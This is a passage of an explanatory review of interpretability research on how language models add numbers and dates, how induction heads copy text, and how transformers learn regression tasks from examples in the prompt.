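Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its vector. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. The transformer scored 85 for remainders after division by 10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had an even stronger period-10 wave but scored close to 0. This is possible because the average vectors for numbers ending in 3 and in 4 can differ even when the individual numbers are so scattered that the two groups overlap.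 Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, largely fixed its low score.

The researchers then altered the training text to find out where the usable information comes from:

| Training text | Score for remainders on division by 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
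| Sequences of only two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The waves persisted through all these changes, but the usable remainders depended on which words and other numbers appeared near each number. These remainders also helped with later learning. The model trained on the original text learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers much faster than the one trained on random numbers.

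Accuracy for remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed close to chance throughout, so the invented rule about division by three in the 226 − 68 example is a less likely heuristic than a rule about last digits.

Training on sums alone can also produce the circles, depending on how the model receives the numbers. When nine-digit numbers were split into three-digit tokens, the model had to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, and it learned almost perfect remainders for 2, 5 and 10. When each number was a single token, the representations varied from run to run, and one run never generalized. The number base also matters. Models trained on base-15 sums learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while those trained on sums in base 16, whose only prime factor is 2, learned no usable remainders.

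During training on ordinary text, both the waves and the usable remainders grew smoothly, without the sudden jump that occurs in grokking. Fu and colleagues measured how the model represents numbers, not how well it adds, so its addition could still have improved suddenly.

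## One addition mechanism used for numbers, dates and word problems

Researchers usually test a model's arithmetic neurons on written sums, where a neuron that responds only to certain last digits looks narrow. But ordinary text also requires addition without a plus sign, for example in timetables, price lists and questions about dates. A model could learn separate rules for each of these, or it could use the same neurons for all of them, in which case a set of simple rules would apply fairly generally.

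### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as "What month is six months after August?" For that question, the model seems to treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14 with the Fourier features it uses for ordinary sums, and only then convert 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so the model could have instead rotated August halfway around a circle of twelve months, much as the Clock network adds numbers.

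To find where this happens, the researchers first had to locate each piece of information in the model. The residual stream at the last token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and they looked for a few directions in it (usually 8 or 16) that carry, say, the starting month. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns these directions from pairs of questions. Take "six months after October" and "two months after April". If the search has found the starting month, copying only that part of the vector from the October question to the April question should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. The swap is

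h′ = h + R(Rᵀh\* − Rᵀh),

where h is the vector from the April question, h\* is the vector from the October question, and the columns of R are the directions. The rest of h stays as it was. The search adjusts R, but not the model's weights, until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The table shows how often they did so at layer 18, on pairs of questions that the search had not used.

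| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Immediately after the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often. So this MLP apparently takes the two inputs and outputs the answer in all four tasks. The two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate, possibly because the model has already begun to mix them by then.

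The model does not appear to use the circle of months in this step. Probes detected the circle at the word "August" throughout the network, but at the last token they detected it reliably only from about layers 22–25, after the model had combined the inputs.

### Swaps between sums and dates

If layer 18 outputs a number, that number should still work when moved to a different task. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, which should make the model answer February whatever the question was. At layer 18, copying from sums produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers normal questions correctly.

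Swaps in the other direction, from months to sums, also worked. When the researchers copied the answer from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the predicted answer was 14 (8 + 6). These swaps produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. (The sums in calendar questions are always small, so the model may not represent the hundreds.) The swaps never made the model answer a sum with a month. They also gave different results for 3 and 15, although both numbers stand for March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a position in the year.

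The model's mistakes fit this two-step account. Questions about months were easy as long as the answer fell in the same year, and much harder otherwise:

| Task | Answer within the same cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

If the model worked by rotating around a circle of months, passing December should be no harder than passing June. Feucht and colleagues also took months questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and copied its internal representation of the answer into an addition problem. In 63% of these interventions, the model produced the correct total (30 in this example). In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

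How the model makes this conversion is unknown. It does badly when asked directly for a remainder, as in "What is (10 + 20) mod 12?", so it probably doesn't use a general procedure for remainders. It may have learned the month for each small total separately, which would explain why its accuracy falls as the totals grow. If so, the model uses a general method for the addition and something closer to a lookup table for the conversion.

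The model's numbering of weekdays is also less clear than its numbering of months. Swaps between sums and weekdays only made sense if Monday counted as 5, but direct edits of the number circles worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues suggest that weekdays lack a standard numbering, and they don't claim to understand the one the model uses.

### The 28 neurons in layer 18

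Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. For each neuron in the layer 18 MLP, they measured how much of its fixed vector lies along the answer directions for plain sums. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, passed their threshold. Sixteen neurons passed the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 left in the MLP | Chance |
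|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The calendar rows cover questions that add at most one full cycle. Removing 28 neurons did far more damage than removing the roughly 14,000 others in the same MLP, so the general harm from ablation does not fully explain the loss. Removing the 28 neurons also lowered accuracy on other wordings, for example from 86% to 48% when the prompt mentioned learning 24-hour time in the military.

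When only the 28 neurons remained in layer 18, the other 31 layers were still intact, and those layers bring the two numbers together and turn the result into an answer. The test therefore does not show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. Without them, the model still did much better than chance on calendar questions, so it must have another way to get at least part of the answer.

The 28 neurons are the ones that work in groups, with one group for each number circle. For "four hours after 18:00", or 18 + 4 = 22, four of the groups combine the positions as follows:

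| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum | Numbers at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, … |

Any number that fits the last row also fits the others, but the smaller circles help separate 22 from its neighbours, just as extra circles do in the Clock. If each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, 22 scores 4 in total and 21 scores −1 + 0.31 + 0.81 + 0.95 = 1.07.

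However, the four circles can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42. The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 could help, but they barely activated on this question, so the number's rough size must come from somewhere else. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods. When only the 28 neurons were left in the MLP, most of the errors on plain sums came from adding two large numbers.

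Goodfire attributes the reuse to the limited number of parameters in a network, since one shared mechanism needs fewer parameters than several separate ones. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't test it because it did not follow the model through training. The study also covered only one model and only questions that count forwards, so it is unknown whether the same neurons help with questions like "four months before July".

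### Symbols, code and word problems

Llama-3-8B got 97% of a set of multiplications right when they were written in Python code, 75% when written in plain symbols, and 65% when written as word problems. This may be because the model uses different neurons for each format. Naganna and colleagues tested this explanation in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models.

For each format, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons by their effect on problems the model had solved, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50–100 neurons in each layer and declined when weaker ones were included. So the most important neurons are mostly shared across formats, while the less important ones are more specialized.

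For addition and subtraction, keeping only about 100–500 shared neurons per layer in the late MLPs gave nearly the same faithfulness as the full model. Ablating the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons did little harm.

Naganna and colleagues looked for calculations that the model got right in code or in a word problem but wrong in symbolic form. They then reran the symbolic version with the shared neurons' activations from the successful run. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, while those from code gave more variable results. Transferring the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

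Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem from the percentages, because the copied activations come from the second half of the network, at the last token, where the model is already assembling the answer. Copying them may only transfer a finished answer, which would work even if the model had computed it differently in the two formats.

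A control with mismatched sums is relevant to this problem. If activations from a successful run of 20 + 30 made the model answer 50 to a different sum, the neurons would clearly be carrying the answer itself. The researchers included such a control in their design, but their discussion compares the successful transfers only with random ones.

The neurons' roles give some independent support. The researchers used the method of Nikankin and colleagues to sort the shared neurons into types of heuristic separately for each format. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 54% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same set of types in all three formats, compared with about 5% by chance. For the other operations, only 20–25% did, but most neurons still had largely overlapping types.

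These results cover only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and answers that fit into one token. The experiments did not alter the attention heads or earlier layers, where the model would have to identify which numbers in a word problem to add. Processing in those components could differ greatly between formats even if they share the final calculation.

### When the model fails to use the shared neurons

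A study of more models found much less overlap. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared sums in numerals with the same sums in English, Spanish and Italian words. They tested 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters and identified the most important 1% of MLP neurons for each format. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

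| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each set are also in the other. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the sets share far more neurons than expected by chance, but too few to suggest a single mechanism for all formats.

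The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons only on problems the model had solved, while de Varda and colleagues included the many worded sums that models got wrong. De Varda and colleagues also found that the neurons for numerals contributed more on the worded sums that models solved. The answer was almost always wrong when these neurons contributed little, and a large contribution made a correct answer more likely but far from certain. So the models may well have one main mechanism for addition and often fail to use it when the numbers are in words.

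Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested whether such circuits depend on the calculation or on the words and symbols in the prompt. In five models, the circuits for "2 \* 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were relatively similar. The circuit for spelling out the expression in words, without calculating it, was less similar, although the input was the same. Grammar tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", used largely separate circuits. Word problems fell between calculating and spelling out, but the models solved only 11–37% of them, so this result is weak evidence.

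High faithfulness in several formats would not prove that a circuit is one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box and searched for one circuit for both. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, but it combined two mechanisms, since circuits found on either task alone failed on the other. This is less of a concern for Naganna and colleagues' result because they kept only neurons that mattered in every format. Rai and colleagues' arithmetic results also suggest that variants of addition share mechanisms. Across five pairs of variants in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs and in one direction for the other two.

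### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The evidence covering the widest range of contexts comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the method of *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Single neurons often have several unrelated functions, so this method trains a replacement model to imitate the MLPs with units called features, which are easier to interpret. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers traced how the features influence one another, then changed some of them in the real model to see whether the predicted effects occurred.

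"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95.

The rough path only needs to be off by less than 5 to pick the right answer, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. There is also no need to carry a 1 from the last digit, because the rough path already covers the tens.

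The model's explanation of its arithmetic does not match this mechanism. When asked how it got 95, it gave the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and separately learned to calculate them.

Lindsey and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature is active. Many of these contained no written sum:

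- In a table of astronomical measurements, one measurement began at minute 6. The earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45.
- In a table of costs, the figures rose by roughly $9,000 per row, and the model had to continue from $26,880 to $35,820.
- In a list of academic references, the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume numbers count up from the year before the journal's first volume, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

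To test causation in the journal example, the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The model therefore used the same addition-table entry for a bibliography as for a plain sum.

The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) \* 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the same addition features combine with them to help produce 27.

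These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. They also couldn't explain how the model detects that a reference or a table requires addition, or how it finds the numbers to add. In the journal example, the model has to retrieve the approximate founding year of *Polymer* before any of the addition features can help.

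### Narrow rules with many uses

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" covers only two of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 6 + 9 and 9 + 6. That makes it about as narrow as a heuristic can be in what it computes, but it is general in where the model uses it. Because a part can be narrow in one sense and general in the other, the two need separate tests.

A model that relies on a bag of heuristics doesn't have to learn addition separately for sums, calendars and bibliographies if it can reuse the same heuristics in each. Once it has an addition table, it only needs to find the right numbers in a new kind of text and pass them to the table. Citations of the journal *Polymer* and calculations with months require different knowledge, but the model can use the same addition table for both.

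The model can then gain a whole group of abilities by learning this one connecting step, without any change to the addition itself. Depending on this step can also make it fail. In Llama-3.1-8B, many wrong answers about months followed a correct sum, and when models got worded sums wrong, the neurons for numerals had often contributed little. Models reuse other operations in this way too. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found that they reuse a mechanism that tracks how much of a text is left to write.

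## Induction heads

Language models also reuse a mechanism much simpler than addition, the induction head. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If an article has mentioned Zelda Okafor and the name Zelda comes up again, the head raises the probability that the next word is Okafor. Induction heads are the best-known general mechanism in language models, and researchers have studied how they work, when they form and which training data produce them.

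### How two heads copy a name

An induction head can't do this alone. Every attention head compares a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key, and attends most to the positions where the two match best. To find "Okafor", the induction head needs a position right after "Zelda". But in the first layer, the key at "Okafor" depends only on the token "Okafor", not on the token before it.

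A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, supplies this information. At every position, it attends to the token just before and writes a record of it to the residual stream. Take the text "Zelda Okafor sang while Zelda", with one token per word:

| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head | Matches the current token, "Zelda"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zelda | none | no |
| 2 | Okafor | comes after "Zelda" | yes |
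| 3 | sang | comes after "Okafor" | no |
| 4 | while | comes after "sang" | no |
| 5 | Zelda (current) | comes after "while" | no |

The induction head makes its query from the current token and its keys from these records. The only match is at position 2, so the head attends there and copies the token "Okafor" by raising its logit. In general, the two heads complete the pattern A B … A with B.

None of these steps depends on what A and B are. Unlike a memorized table of word pairs, the circuit therefore works for a first name and a surname that never appeared together in training. A table covering every possible pair would also need about 4.3 billion entries for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

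The circuit is a general algorithm for continuing a repeated sequence, but only a heuristic for predicting ordinary text, which doesn't always repeat itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

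### From a two-layer model to larger ones

Elhage and colleagues discovered the circuit in 2021 in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They compared the weights of the two layers to see which second-layer heads read what a first-layer head had written. Only one first-layer head, a previous-token head, had a significant connection of this kind. The second-layer heads that read from it could find the right position even in a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

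Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. In large models, it is hard to identify the circuit from the weights, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence that appears twice. The head must attend to the token that induction would predict next, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise that token's logit. A common measure of prefix matching is

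score = (1/n) × sum over i = n + 1, …, 2n of attention from position i to position i − n + 1,

where n is the length of the sequence. If n = 50, token 51 repeats token 1, so the head should attend to token 2. A perfect head scores 1.

They also used a broad measure of in-context learning: how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference in loss was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss). It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed in the same period, when the training loss also had a bump. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they showed little in-context learning.

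To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key included some of the previous token's key:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Okafor" now contains information about "Zelda", so a single layer is enough. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why this adds to the evidence from ablation. Removing a head from a finished model can show that the model needs it at that point, but not that the ability first appeared because the head formed.

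The ablations were nevertheless the strongest evidence for small models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads actually raised the score, probably because it damaged the model's ordinary predictions and left more for the context to contribute. The score is therefore an imperfect measure of the ability. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

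| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

They thought the most serious alternative for large models was that other pairs of cooperating heads form at the same time as induction heads. Large models have room for many such pairs, which together might contribute more than the induction heads do.

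### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Some induction heads do more than copy exact tokens. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that also helped translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another worked on lists that labelled each type of phrase with a number. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", another month and animal, rather than to "grey bird". On similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions. These hand-picked examples don't establish how common such heads are.

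Copying token by token is awkward for translation because a word may have a different number of tokens in each language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) therefore searched systematically for heads that copy whole words, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their test used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained random tokens, the word, the same random tokens again, and then only "w". The researchers took a head's output from the position just before this last "w" and patched it into a prompt whose first half did not contain the word. A head that copies one token at a time should make only "w" more likely, so if "ax" also becomes more likely, the head is probably carrying the whole word.

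Feucht and colleagues call the heads that did best on this test concept induction heads. Most of these were not the heads that copied single random tokens (token heads). When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window", while concept heads attended to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word.

The researchers then ablated each type of head while Llama-2-7B worked on lists of ten words:

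| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | fails | little change |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | little change | accuracy drops |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it was prompted to copy. Two other models gave similar results, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

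A patching experiment supports the idea that concept heads carry meanings. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the meaning of the output but not its language, which depends on other heads.

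Token and concept heads seem to follow much the same procedure of finding the relevant place in the text and copying what is there. Concept heads are more widely useful because earlier layers have already combined the tokens into a meaning. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had been good at copying single tokens earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

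### Which data make the heads form

Copying pays off only if the training text repeats itself. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared with a successor comes up again, and reliability is how often the same successor then follows. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different values of each. Induction heads formed when, roughly,

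reliability > 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

If 10% of tokens repeat an earlier token, the same successor must follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are repeats, it must follow about 89% of the time. This reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and the same successor followed 90% of the time, but not when these percentages were swapped, although both texts contain equally many repeated pairs. In the second text, copying the earlier successor would give the wrong token nine times out of ten.

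Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, searched real training data for the examples responsible for induction heads. They estimated how much each example strengthened the induction heads of four small Pythia models, then retrained the models with the most influential examples (at most 10% of the data) either removed or duplicated. Removing them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of repeated nonsense.

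In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads. This strengthens the case that the heads cause in-context learning in models that have MLPs and are trained on natural text. However, repetitive examples might also teach a model other ways to use its context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors could be involved.

### One jump or several steps

Aoyama and colleagues could predict when the heads form from two training settings, the number of sequences in each weight update (B) and the number of tokens in each sequence (C):

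training tokens needed ≈ 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 46 million training tokens with 16 sequences per update, and after about 410 million with 512. Predictions and observations correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore predict before training starts when this sudden change will happen, which Nanda and colleagues could not do for grokking. But researchers first had to fit the formula to many runs in which the heads had already formed.

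How sudden the change looks depends partly on how often researchers save the model. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model, and these show a clear jump. They had only 14 or 15 of each large model, saved at step counts that doubled each time, so the period from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans about one interval between snapshots.

A simplified model suggests that the circuit forms in stages. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to read a list of items and labels and then give the label for one of the items. They proved that, under idealized conditions, 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Experiments showed that only three of these matter for the induction head, and a further proof established the order in which they grow:

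1. The output layer learns to use what the second attention head retrieves. This head still attends to everything about equally, so the model predicts an average of the items and labels, which is better than nothing.
2. The second head learns to look for the label that belongs to the item. It can do so because even an untrained first head passes on a faint trace of the item before each label.
3. The first head learns to attend to the item just before each label. This happens quickly once the rest of the circuit is in place.

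The time for the first stage grows in proportion to the number of item-label pairs, and the total time grows with the square of that number, so doubling the list makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. This seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that longer sequences led to induction heads after fewer updates. They explain a similar conflict with another study by suggesting that longer natural texts provide more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from, whereas extra length in an artificial retrieval task mainly adds distractions.

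Chen and colleagues also found gradual progress behind the jump. The influential examples were spread evenly through the period of training they studied, and those from before or after the jump sped up the heads' formation as effectively as those from the middle. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples during the critical period. The change seems to build up over many ordinary examples rather than come from a special batch of data. Harder tasks may involve more than one jump. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a single learning phase for the standard induction task but several for the harder task of in-context meta-learning.

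The induction algorithm can also persist while the heads that implement it change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. Induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training, but of all the heads in the first or final set, only about a third were in both. In one model, the two strongest early heads attended to the correct position over 150 times as much as to a typical one. By the end of training they had almost completely stopped doing this, and other heads had taken over.

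### The limits of copying

An induction head can complete "226 − 68 =" with 158 if the same equation appeared earlier in the prompt, but it can't work out the answer. Concept heads are more flexible because they can help translate a word, but they also depend on something already in the text.

The jump also accounts for little of the difference between weak and strong models. After it, two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model of Olsson and colleagues all had a loss about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, and further training hardly changed this. The large models were better at predicting every part of a text, and most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, when there was very little to copy.

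## How models learn a task from examples in the prompt

A model can complete "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" with "late". Copying doesn't explain this, because "late" isn't in the prompt. The model has to work out from two examples that it should give opposites. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and it is what most of them mean by in-context learning.

When a prompt shows a language model several words paired with their opposites, the network may run a general learning algorithm that fits a rule to the examples. Or it may have learned to give opposites during training and use the examples only to recognize which known task the prompt calls for. Tasks unlike any in the training data can distinguish these explanations, because recognition can't help with them. Nobody can list every task in a language model's training text, so much of the evidence comes from small transformers trained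 on tasks that researchers designed.

### Linear regression from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts made of numbers. Each example paired an input x, a list of 20 numbers, with the output

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

Each prompt used a different set of 20 hidden weights w, and the model had to predict y for a new x. The model's own weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so it could only predict y by using the examples.

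The standard method is least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest total squared error. It finds the true w exactly after 20 examples. The transformer came close, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1.

Recalling weights from training can't explain this result. The model was trained on 32 million random sets of hidden weights, but using the best match among them would still give an error of about 0.2. A version trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well, although its best match would give an error of about 0.5.

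The transformer is less reliable outside its training range. Least squares still works perfectly when every input is tripled, but the transformer's error after 40 examples rose to 0.58. Tripling the hidden weights instead raised the error only to 0.028. The transformer seems to have learned a good approximation to least squares for inputs of the size it was trained on.

Other transformers learned more complicated functions in the same way. On small decision trees, one transformer's error after 100 examples in the prompt was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. The transformer had an advantage because it had trained on trees of exactly this shape.

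### One step of gradient descent

These results show how well the network predicts, but not how it computes its predictions. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that it runs a small version of gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks.

Take a prompt with two examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), and the query x = 3. The answer is 6, because y is always 2x. Gradient descent starts from a guess for the slope w and changes it so as to reduce the squared error:

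change in w = −(η/N) × sum over the examples of (w × xᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢ,

where N is the number of examples and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With w = 0 and η = 0.2, this gives

change in w = −(0.2/2) × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = 1.

The slope is now 1, so the prediction for the query is 3. Another step raises the slope to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and each further step halves the remaining error.

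An attention head can do the first step without ever storing a slope. Starting from w = 0, the prediction after one step is

(η/N) × sum of yᵢ × (xᵢ × x_query) = 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.

Attention computes nearly the same thing. The head compares the query with each example's input and copies each yᵢ in proportion to the match. A standard head first turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, but von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, which skips this step.

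They then trained a single linear attention layer on regression prompts, starting from random weights. Apart from a difference in scale, it ended up with nearly the same weights as their hand-built version. Its errors also grew as gradient descent's did when the inputs were larger than in training. The match in both weights and errors is good evidence that this small network runs a step of gradient descent.

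In that experiment, each token contained both x and y. When x and y were separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent. Its first layer apparently combined each x with its y, much as a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next for an induction head to use.

### Faster methods in deeper networks

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched their performance with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) also found that the best description changes with depth. Shallow networks resembled gradient descent, deeper ones resembled ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and still deeper ones resembled ordinary least squares.

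Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that the transformers use something closer to Newton's method. In the example, the exact slope is the sum of xᵢyᵢ divided by the sum of xᵢ², or 10/5 = 2. Newton's method replaces the division with repeated multiplication. It improves an estimate m of 1/5 by the rule

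new m = 2m − 5m²,

and the slope is 10 × m. The table compares the two methods from a starting slope of 1:

| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Fu and colleagues read a prediction from each layer of a trained transformer and found that the predictions improved at the rate of Newton's method, with each middle layer matching about three steps of it. Gradient descent would have needed hundreds of steps to match the improvement from some single layers. The transformer also did well on inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others, which slow gradient descent down.

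But a similar rate of improvement doesn't prove that the steps are the same. Fu and colleagues also note later work by other researchers in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method, so the gradient descent and Newton accounts may largely agree. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives hand-built weights that let a transformer directly compute the exact least-squares answer to a simple regression task, though training might not find those weights.

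### Whether this carries over to language models

The trained networks described so far were all tested on the same kind of task they were trained on. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that language models learn from ordinary text, and that a network's ability to run gradient descent doesn't show that pretraining makes it do so.

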